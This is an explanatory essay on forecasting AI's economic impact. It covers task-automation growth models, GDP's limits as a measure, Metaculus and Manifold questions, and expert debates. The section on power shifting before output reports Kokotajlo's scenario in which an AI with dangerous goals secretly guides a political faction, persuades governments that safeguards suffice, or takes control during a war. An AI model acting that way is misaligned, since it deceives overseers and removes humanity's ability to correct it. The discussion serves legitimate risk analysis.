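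Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Jones's formula predicts this unless AI is also very productive. With Jones's starting values, if AI had fully taken over 26 percent of the human tasks, progress would be only 1.2 times as fast at the present productivity of machines. To double the pace, machines would have to be nearly four times as productive as they are now. A shortage of chips for experiments could hold the pace down further.

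Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how far AI could get with less supervision. They gave agents based on Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are far too few to estimate coverage, but they show why the share of code that AI writes can be a poor guide to the share of research it can do, since competent engineering did not produce research that the experts would accept.

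### Much more code and a few more releases

Software is the clearest example so far of AI speeding up one task much more than it increases final output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A company that measured only coding activity could think its programmers had become almost three times as productive.

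These numbers fit the task model, but they can't determine how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose coding activity rises to 2.8 times its old level while design, testing and everything else stay the same. At σ = 0.5, releases rise by 30 percent if coding originally accounted for about 36 percent of spending. At σ = 1, where the gains have no upper limit, the same rise requires an original coding share of about 25 percent.

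| Amount of coding | Releases at σ = 0.5 | Releases at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as much | 1.3 times as many | 1.3 times as many |
| 10 times as much | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited | 1.6 times | No limit |

The 180 percent is the top of a range, so the fitted shares are only illustrative. Reliable figures for what companies spend on coding would help distinguish the two cases. Companies may also need time to reorganise. If AI does more of the testing and design, releases could catch up with the growth in code.

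Downloads did not increase along with releases. The extra programs may have been less useful than the earlier ones, or people may not have had time to try them. If people lacked time, much of the new software could go unused even if AI also sped up testing and design.

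## Is a growth rate a good test of whether AI has become transformative?

A growth rate is a reasonable test of whether AI has already transformed the economy, but it gives poor early warning and could miss a transformation that isn't mainly economic. If world output grew by 30 percent in a year, almost everyone would agree that something enormous had happened. Ordinary growth is harder to interpret, because AI might have changed little, or it might have produced benefits that GDP leaves out or had its first large effects on politics or war.

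### Ratios of growth rates

Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth and objected to its use of ratios. Davidson had reasoned that since world growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones replied that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting rate. If growth began at 0.03 percent, it rose a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning 300 percent growth would have a precedent. There is stronger historical evidence that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

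Davidson partly accepted this. He suggested counting only growth rates that societies had sustained while output doubled several times, which rules out rates arbitrarily close to zero. He also imagined two economists in 1600 arguing about whether 3 percent growth was possible. The one who says it is, citing an earlier tenfold rise in the growth rate, turns out to be right. But Davidson knows what happened after 1600, and an economist who made the same argument in 1900 would not yet have been proved right.

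If absolute increases are the right comparison, world growth of about 6 percent would be enough for AI to count as transformative.

How long the growth lasts matters at least as much as its rate. At 30 percent a year, income would be about 700 times as high after 25 years (Jones rounds this to 1,000). By comparison, average American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson preferred to consider ten years of such growth, which would bring roughly as much technological progress as the past century. Jones found this shorter period more plausible.

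### Goods that become almost free

GDP counts goods at their market prices, so a good soon has very little weight once its price collapses. Jones gives the example of a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, partly because farmers became so productive.

Suppose a good takes 1 percent of spending, and its quantity doubles every year for ten years while the quantities of all other goods stay the same. At the original prices, GDP would be 11 times as large. Statistical agencies usually update the prices as they go. If the elasticity of substitution between this good and the others (σ) is 0.5, this method gives a GDP increase of only 1 percent over the whole decade.

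The low weight makes some sense, because more corn is worth little to people who already have plenty. But it can make GDP a bad guide to whether people are better off. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Chad Jones (2026) imagine an economy that produces only food and becomes 5 percent more productive each year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose productivity grows by only 1 percent a year. People now have music as well as food, but they spend a growing share of their income on music, so GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Without the invention, GDP would eventually have been far larger, although people would have been worse off.

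GDP also leaves out most of what people do for themselves and much of what they get for free. If someone stops paying an accountant $300 and does their tax return with a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300 until the accountant takes on other work and the money is spent on something else.

Past gaps between GDP and broader measures have been modest. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality in an index that was highly correlated with GDP per person across countries. Bunker (2016), in *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*, reports that a later version of their measure grew by 3 percent a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, while the conventional measure grew by 2 percent. A gap of one percentage point a year is far too small to hide a tenfold acceleration in growth. Free AI services could create a larger gap, though, since the 2010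 index has no separate entry for free services.

### Growth that arrives late

Output can't double every two and a half years unless firms replace a lot of equipment. Jones pointed out in his review that something much better than the airplane would make airports, airlines and pilots' skills obsolete, and that the people who would lose from this would try to stop it.

Cotra's definition avoids the problem by assuming that people use AI wherever it is profitable. But national statistics can't show what output would be under that assumption, so someone has to estimate the growth rate with a model.

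Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, hosts a question by Aldred and Barnett (2023) on how long after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) world GDP will first exceed its previous annual high by 25 percent. In April 2026, the median forecast was about four years, with a middle range from about one year before AGI to 16 years after.

Regulation could make the delay much longer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers a world where governments keep very capable AI from making innovations in housing or medicine. Growth would then understate what AI can do, though it would still reflect how much AI has changed the economy. Davidson expected such barriers to delay explosive growth rather than prevent it, because if one region let AI and robots automate its economy, others would probably copy it, or its output would come to dominate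 the world's.

### Power that shifts before output does

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who worry about AI risk should care most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce that risk. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different AI capabilities and may follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to happen together has to explain why the capabilities and delays should match.

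Cost is one reason they might not. AI has to be cheaper than human workers before it can replace them throughout the economy, but a system that secretly guides a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. Designing robots and building factories also takes years, and wars and political struggles can be quicker. An AI with dangerous goals might not need a war if it could persuade governments that the existing safeguards were good enough. Later versions of the argument include a war that destroys most of the economy while AI systems take control, in which case GDP would fall.

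Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The example is weaker than it looks, because growth had already begun to change. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter noted that world population growth had reached 0.18 percent a year by 1700, twice the preceding figure. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points still held.

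One reply is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30 percent of human tasks, and by then AI might also be able to cause a point of no return. Anthropic's model suggests that faster growth would be visible earlier. In its "substantial" scenario, AI does or helps with 12 percent of human work, and the American economy already grows by 5.4 percent a year.

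Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return could come first, not that it will. That possibility makes ordinary growth a poor reason to feel safe, but it doesn't make growth a poor measure of AI's economic effects. He thinks the stock market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better proxy for what he cares about. It could rise before GDP does, though it also rises and falls with investors' enthusiasm.

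### Other yardsticks

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that should appear before growth explodes. *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation from his work, in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is 1.25. Because capital replaces workers fairly easily, capital's share of income keeps rising.

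Capital's share of income is worth watching because, in a simplified version of the model, growth depends on it. If the effective amount of capital grows by exactly 10 percent a year, output grows by 10 percent times that share, so growth is 4 percent when the share is 40 percent and 9 percent when it is 90 percent. The share takes about 20 years to rise from 40 to 50 percent. Changes come faster in the full model because extra output pays for extra capital.

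According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a short summary of Nordhaus's paper, he expected productivity growth to speed up and capital's share of income to approach 100 percent if a growth explosion were near, but productivity growth was slowing. Four of his six predictions had the wrong sign, and he concluded that an explosion was unlikely before 2100.

The newer evidence is limited but doesn't contradict him. Computers' share of American private business income has fallen since the dot-com boom, and by mid-2026 AI had probably raised productivity by only about 0.3 percent. However, his tests might give little warning of a fast change. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent by 2030. That scenario hardly differs from the modest one before 2028, so the signs would appear at about the same time as the growth.

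Trammell and Chad Jones propose measuring well-being by how much people will pay to stay alive. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. As Pethokoukis explains in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, this puts the value of a statistical life at $10 million. The value rises when life gets better, but also when an extra dollar matters less to people. The interest rate and people's impatience reveal how quickly a dollar is losing its importance, which gives the formula

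growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

The draft of March 2026 estimates that well-being in the United States grew 2.3 percent a year (6.0 + 1 − 4.7) between 1940 and 2024, a total increase of about sevenfold. With an alternative series for the value of life, the increase is about fivefold. Conventional calculations based on consumption give roughly a doubling.

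The method could pick up benefits from AI that GDP misses, as Trammell and Jones suggest, but it is much too sensitive to its assumptions to serve as a test yet. In the same draft, well-being falls by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, which would leave Americans about a fifth worse off. If the right interest rate is 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, Trammell and Jones find that well-being has more than halved since 1940. People might also pay more to avoid death because they fear it more, for example after they stop believing in an afterlife.

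Thresholds based on the tasks AI can perform can be applied without waiting for AI to be adopted. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson starts from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and measures how long it takes to reach 100 percent. But benchmarks of digital work disagree so widely that AI could be just short of the 20 percent threshold or far beyond it.

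Benjamin Jones's threshold of tenfold progress in a chosen field has the advantage that researchers can often measure the outcome directly. If the number of transistors on a chip normally doubles every two years, it would have to double about every ten weeks to meet the threshold. Other outcomes have a ceiling. A survival rate of 70 percent that normally rises by half a point a year would reach 100 percent after six years of tenfold progress.

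### A question that can be settled

A forecasting question needs an exact threshold for very fast growth. A Metaculus question from 2020 uses the first year in which world output, adjusted for inflation, is more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year. In November 2025, the median forecast was January 2055. By April 2026, it had moved to October 2059, with a middle range from August 2038 to 2134.

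Comparing output with its highest earlier level excludes rebounds. If a war cut output by 25 percent and the economy fully recovered the next year, growth that year would be 33 percent, but output would only be back at its old peak. The Manifold prediction market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* uses the same rule. One commenter there put world growth in 2021 at 9 percent, and another replied that output was only 2.6 percent above its earlier peak.

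The number of years a test covers also affects which economies pass it. An economy that grew by 25 percent a year for a century would pass Cotra's test but never meet either site's condition. A single year of 30 percent growth would meet that condition, even if growth then returned to 3 percent. That single year would not satisfy Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020), because one year at 30 percent and nine at 3 percent average less than 6. In June 2025, the median forecast for that question was December 2052.

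Growth over periods shorter than a year is an even riskier test. Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high before 2030?* copies a Metaculus question that originally required annualised quarterly growth above 13.4 percent. A 3.2 percent rise in output over three months would be enough, and that might happen in any sharp recovery. The question now requires growth of more than 8.7 percent over a year.

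Measuring growth for the whole world makes the condition harder to meet. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent and the rest of the world by 3 percent, world growth would be just under 10 percent. We could detect such a change sooner by looking at the leading economies.

The result can also depend on how statisticians combine countries' growth rates. Suppose rich countries grow by 50 percent and poor ones by 5 percent. At market exchange rates, rich countries might account for 60 percent of world output, which gives world growth of 32 percent. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries might reduce the rich countries' share to 40 percent and world growth to 23 percent. Manifold's rules require adjusting for inflation and name the World Bank, the IMF and the UN as sources, but don't specify which of these methods to use.

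Forecasts can differ widely even when the question is carefully worded. In July 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance of a year with 30 percent growth before 2043 at 45 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet against such a year, and in December 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave him an 84 percent chance of winning, which implies only about a 16 percent chance that it will happen.

Metaculus forecasts also conflict with each other. In November 2025, the forecast for the highest growth rate in any year this century had a median of 11.2 percent and an upper quartile of 30.1 percent, according to figures listed with Barnett's (2020) question, *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* That implies about a one in four chance of growth exceeding 30 percent by 2100, while the main example gave even odds of that by 2055. The two forecasts come from different groups of forecasters,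 and at least one group must be badly wrong.

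## Which values do forecasters disagree about?

For growth up to 2030, the disagreements that matter most are about how much work AI will be able to do and how much of that work people will give it. Forecasts over longer periods also depend on when machines will be able to do physical work and how strong the bottlenecks (σ) are.

The disagreement can't come only from whether forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, although *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that AI researchers expect it and economists mostly don't. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to assume that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist still expected American growth of only 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s.

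### Six positions side by side

A dash in the table means that the work has no single figure for that column.

| | Coverage | Gain per task | Use or speed of adoption | σ | Physical work | Research feedback | Growth and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of tasks | Labour costs fall 27% | 23% of those tasks within ten years | Not needed for small changes | Mostly left out | None | TFP 0.7% higher after ten years |
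| Jones and Tonetti, slow and fast cases | Machines take over 1.7% or 4% of remaining human tasks a year | Machines improve 3.6 or 9.5 points a year faster than people | Immediate once machines are cheaper | 0.3 | Included, at the historical pace | Yes | 2.5% a year by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | 50% of human work | Costs fall 55% | 60% | 0.5 | None | Very weak | 15.4% in the year to 2030 |
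| GATE | Rises with computing power | – | – | – | – | Yes | Depends on the inputs |
| Davidson | Nearly all human work | – | Barriers delay growth | – | Included | Essential | 30% a year, plausible this century |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nearly all human work | – | – | – | Included | Essential | 30% a year, about even odds by 2100 if such AI exists |

GATE is a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI. Its users choose the inputs, so it has no forecast of its own to compare with the others.

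Some of the disagreement in the last column is only about definitions. Acemoglu's 0.7 percent is a total for ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Anthropic's 15.4 percent is for a single year in one country, while Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, considers world output. One country's economy could follow Anthropic's extreme scenario without world output meeting their threshold.

Acemoglu and Anthropic are also closer on task coverage than their results suggest. Acemoglu puts it at 20 percent, as does Anthropic's modest scenario, while Anthropic's substantial scenario puts it at 30 percent. They disagree more about how quickly firms will start using AI for the work it can do.

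### Changing one value at a time

The table below starts from Anthropic's substantial scenario and changes one value at a time, mostly to the figure in the modest or extreme scenario. It uses the paper's equations but assumes that displaced workers find new jobs immediately. Before any value is changed, this gives growth of 5.6 percent in the year to 2030, slightly above the published 5.4 percent.

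| Value changed | Low value | Growth | High value | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.2 | 4.1% | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| Use share | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.6 | 7.8% |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.30 | 5.1% | 0.80 | 6.7% |
| Part of this work that AI does without a worker | 50% | 5.1% | 90% | 6.0% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 4.9% | 0 | 6.4% |
| Extra capital for each 1% rise in rent | 1% | 4.8% | Unlimited | 6.4% |
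| σ | 0.3 | 5.5% | 0.9 | 5.8% |

Coverage and the use share affect growth most, and by about the same amount. σ has little effect, even though economists argue about it so much. No single change brings growth close to 15 percent, but raising coverage, use and gain together gives 15.5 percent, well above the 11.6 percent you would get by adding their separate effects.

Physical work could matter as much as coverage. If robots did as large a share of physical work as AI does of office work in this scenario, with the same savings, growth would be about 8.7 percent.

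A disagreement about dates can easily look like one about how useful AI is. If coverage, use and gain reached the same values two years later, in 2032, growth in the year to 2030 would be 3.4 percent, the same as if the use share were halved.

σ becomes important over longer periods. Suppose machines take over 4 percent of the remaining human work each year, their work is free, capital is unlimited and the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent. At σ = 0.5, growth is then about 11 percent a year. It falls to 8 percent at σ = 0.3 and rises to 15 percent at σ = 2/3. Doubling the speed of automation has an even larger effect, raising growth to about 20 percent.

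The choice of inputs can easily change the estimate. For example, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses nearly the same task share and labour share as Acemoglu but estimates that language models will raise productivity by 20 percent over ten years. It replaces his 27 percent labour saving with a productivity gain of 175 percent, based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It also assumes that automation is profitable for all the exposed tasks, not just 23 percent of them.

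The 20 percent figure is too high even on these assumptions, because work that goes 175 percent faster saves 64 percent of labour costs, not 175 percent. Acemoglu's estimate rises from 0.7 percent to 1.7 percent with the 64 percent saving alone, to 3 percent with full use alone, and to about 7 percent with both.

### Economists, AI experts and superforecasters

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast average American GDP growth for two five-year periods, first based on their own expectations and then assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030.

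| Median forecast | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario requires AI that outperforms every freelance software engineer and robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI or robots can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance of best describing the world in 2030, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

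Economists who expected modest growth often noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. Many of the respondents whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these factors.

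Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between groups. They also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about the technology.

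That is useful evidence, but the survey could miss the kind of growth Davidson has in mind. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so growth from 2025 to 2029 would reflect only the years leading up to it. If a boom began in 2031 and ended by 2044, neither forecast period would include it. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, so someone who expected 30 percent would look much closer to the economists than they were.

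The economists in the sample were younger and more often European than those the researchers had invited, and only two belonged to the group of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

### What American adults expect

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about the inputs to growth rather than growth itself. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how much people would use AI at work and how much time it would save.

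| | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in 2030 | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Use share in 2030 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 |

Anthropic then ran each person's answers through its model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030, with the middle half of results between 3 and 10 percent. This differs from the growth that follows from the three median answers, because the person with the median view of coverage usually doesn't have the median view of everything else. The median result also covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions the model needs.

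People disagreed most about the gain. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it would save at least half. But the disagreement about coverage makes more difference to GDP. With other values as in the substantial scenario and workers changing jobs immediately, the middle half of answers on coverage would put 2030 GDP between 6 and 19 percent above its level without AI, compared with 6 to 12 percent for the middle half of answers on the gain.

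The results are hard to compare with the Forecasting Research Institute's. Its public respondents forecast growth directly, and said it would average 2.4 percent from 2025 to 2029. The higher figure may partly reflect Anthropic's model rather than what people expect to happen to the economy.

### Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. They defined it as growth at least ten times the past century's average, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Assuming that AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

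Clancy's best argument was that automation is nothing new. If machines take over half of the many tasks an invention requires, and the displaced people retrain, the remaining tasks get twice as many workers and take half as long, so progress is twice as fast. But if machines take over only 1 percent of the tasks each year, and inventing gets 1 percent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays constant, much as it did in the twentieth century.

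Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and often required firms to reorganise around them. A general AI could take over many tasks at once, and investors can expand computing power much faster than a population can grow. Even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, he thought automation could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold.

Whether that is right depends on σ. If machine work is free, capital is unlimited and all workers move into the remaining quarter of tasks, output rises 16-fold at σ = 0.5 and 7-fold at σ = 0.3. As σ approaches 0, as in Clancy's example, the increase falls to fourfold. Besiroglu's tenfold increase requires a σ of about 0.4.

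At σ = 0.5, the 16-fold rise would also have to happen within about 17 years to give growth of 20 percent a year. Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would probably require either full automation or much faster automation than in the past. They mainly disagreed about whether AI would bring this about.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow growth. Crops take time to grow, many professions require a licence, and people like to see human performers. He thought no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but all of them together probably would. Besiroglu answered that firms would have enormous incentives to get around them, for example by testing a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one after another. Clancy found many of Besiroglu's answers speculative.

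Besiroglu said Clancy's side would have to show that AI can't automate perhaps a quarter or more of tasks, or that automation will take about a century. He said anyone arguing that a scarce material would stop growth would need to show that it is essential, has no substitute and can't be produced in much larger amounts. Clancy wanted to see a break with the steady automation of the past. He pointed out that the computing power used for AI had grown enormously over the previous decade without any acceleration in economic growth.

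Clancy ended by proposing that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

### Do more artificial researchers keep helping?

Besiroglu also argues for explosive growth in a 2023 paper with Ege Erdil, where the case depends on how much extra research improves technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) explains and disputes their reasoning. If 1 percent more research eventually yields 0.32 percent better technology, growth keeps accelerating as long as 1 percent more capital, including AI workers, raises output by more than 0.68 percent. The two figures then add up to more than 1, so each round of investment funds a larger one.

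The essay objects that the 0.32 comes from a world with ordinary numbers of researchers and would probably fall towards zero as AI multiplied their number. This dispute is factual, but nobody has data on research at anything like that scale. If the figure fell to 0.1, a 1 percent increase in capital would have to raise output by more than 0.9 percent.

The objection is weaker if machines can do all the work. Doubling the machines would then double output even with no new ideas, so any positive return to research would make growth accelerate. Much depends on whether automation is complete and whether land, energy or raw materials run short.

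The essay also argues that people probably wouldn't want to buy so much. A pizzeria can get more efficient as it grows, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help with making hamburgers. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from one fast-growing industry, but it is less persuasive if AI can improve the production of pizza, hamburgers and whatever else people come to want.

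### McCluskey's reply to Jones

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, replied to Chad Jones in July 2026 after hearing him speak. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case Jones considers. He was probably using a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper than the March draft, since he gives σ as 0.2, while the March draft uses 0.3 and has growth of just under 10 percent in 2040.

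McCluskey thinks nearly all of the difference depends on when robots can do general work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030, and reads Jones's slow case as putting it in the 2040s or later. He argues that σ would then no longer matter in the way Jones thinks, because most of the scarce tasks would not need people, and other shortages, such as energy, would limit growth instead.

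His best argument is that AI systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another, which earlier machines could not do. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this effect. McCluskey thinks robot software can already learn about as well as people can and mostly needs more data and computing power, which leaves fairly ordinary hardware engineering as the main obstacle.

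McCluskey's argument is weakest where it moves from office work to physical work. It relies partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which don't test robots. Jones can reply that a century of automation has always left some tasks very hard to automate. His examples include rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of Jones's examples that economic growth requires.

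This makes their disagreement unusually easy to test. If robots were rewiring old buildings more cheaply than electricians by 2031, Jones's slow case would look much too slow. If they still couldn't do it by 2035, McCluskey would have to give up his date, but he could still argue that growth will take off once such robots exist.

McCluskey was one of the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, according to Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). Even in the rapid-progress scenario, which includes very capable robots by 2030, the median superforecaster expected growth of 4 percent in the late 2040s. An earlier date for robots would therefore not be enough to persuade most of them of McCluskey's view. They would also have to believe that firms could build the robots cheaply and put them to work within a few years.

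McCluskey's growth forecast depends on what the robots would cost, but his reply gives no figure. Even full automation would bring growth of 30 percent a year only if the robots were cheap compared with what they produce.
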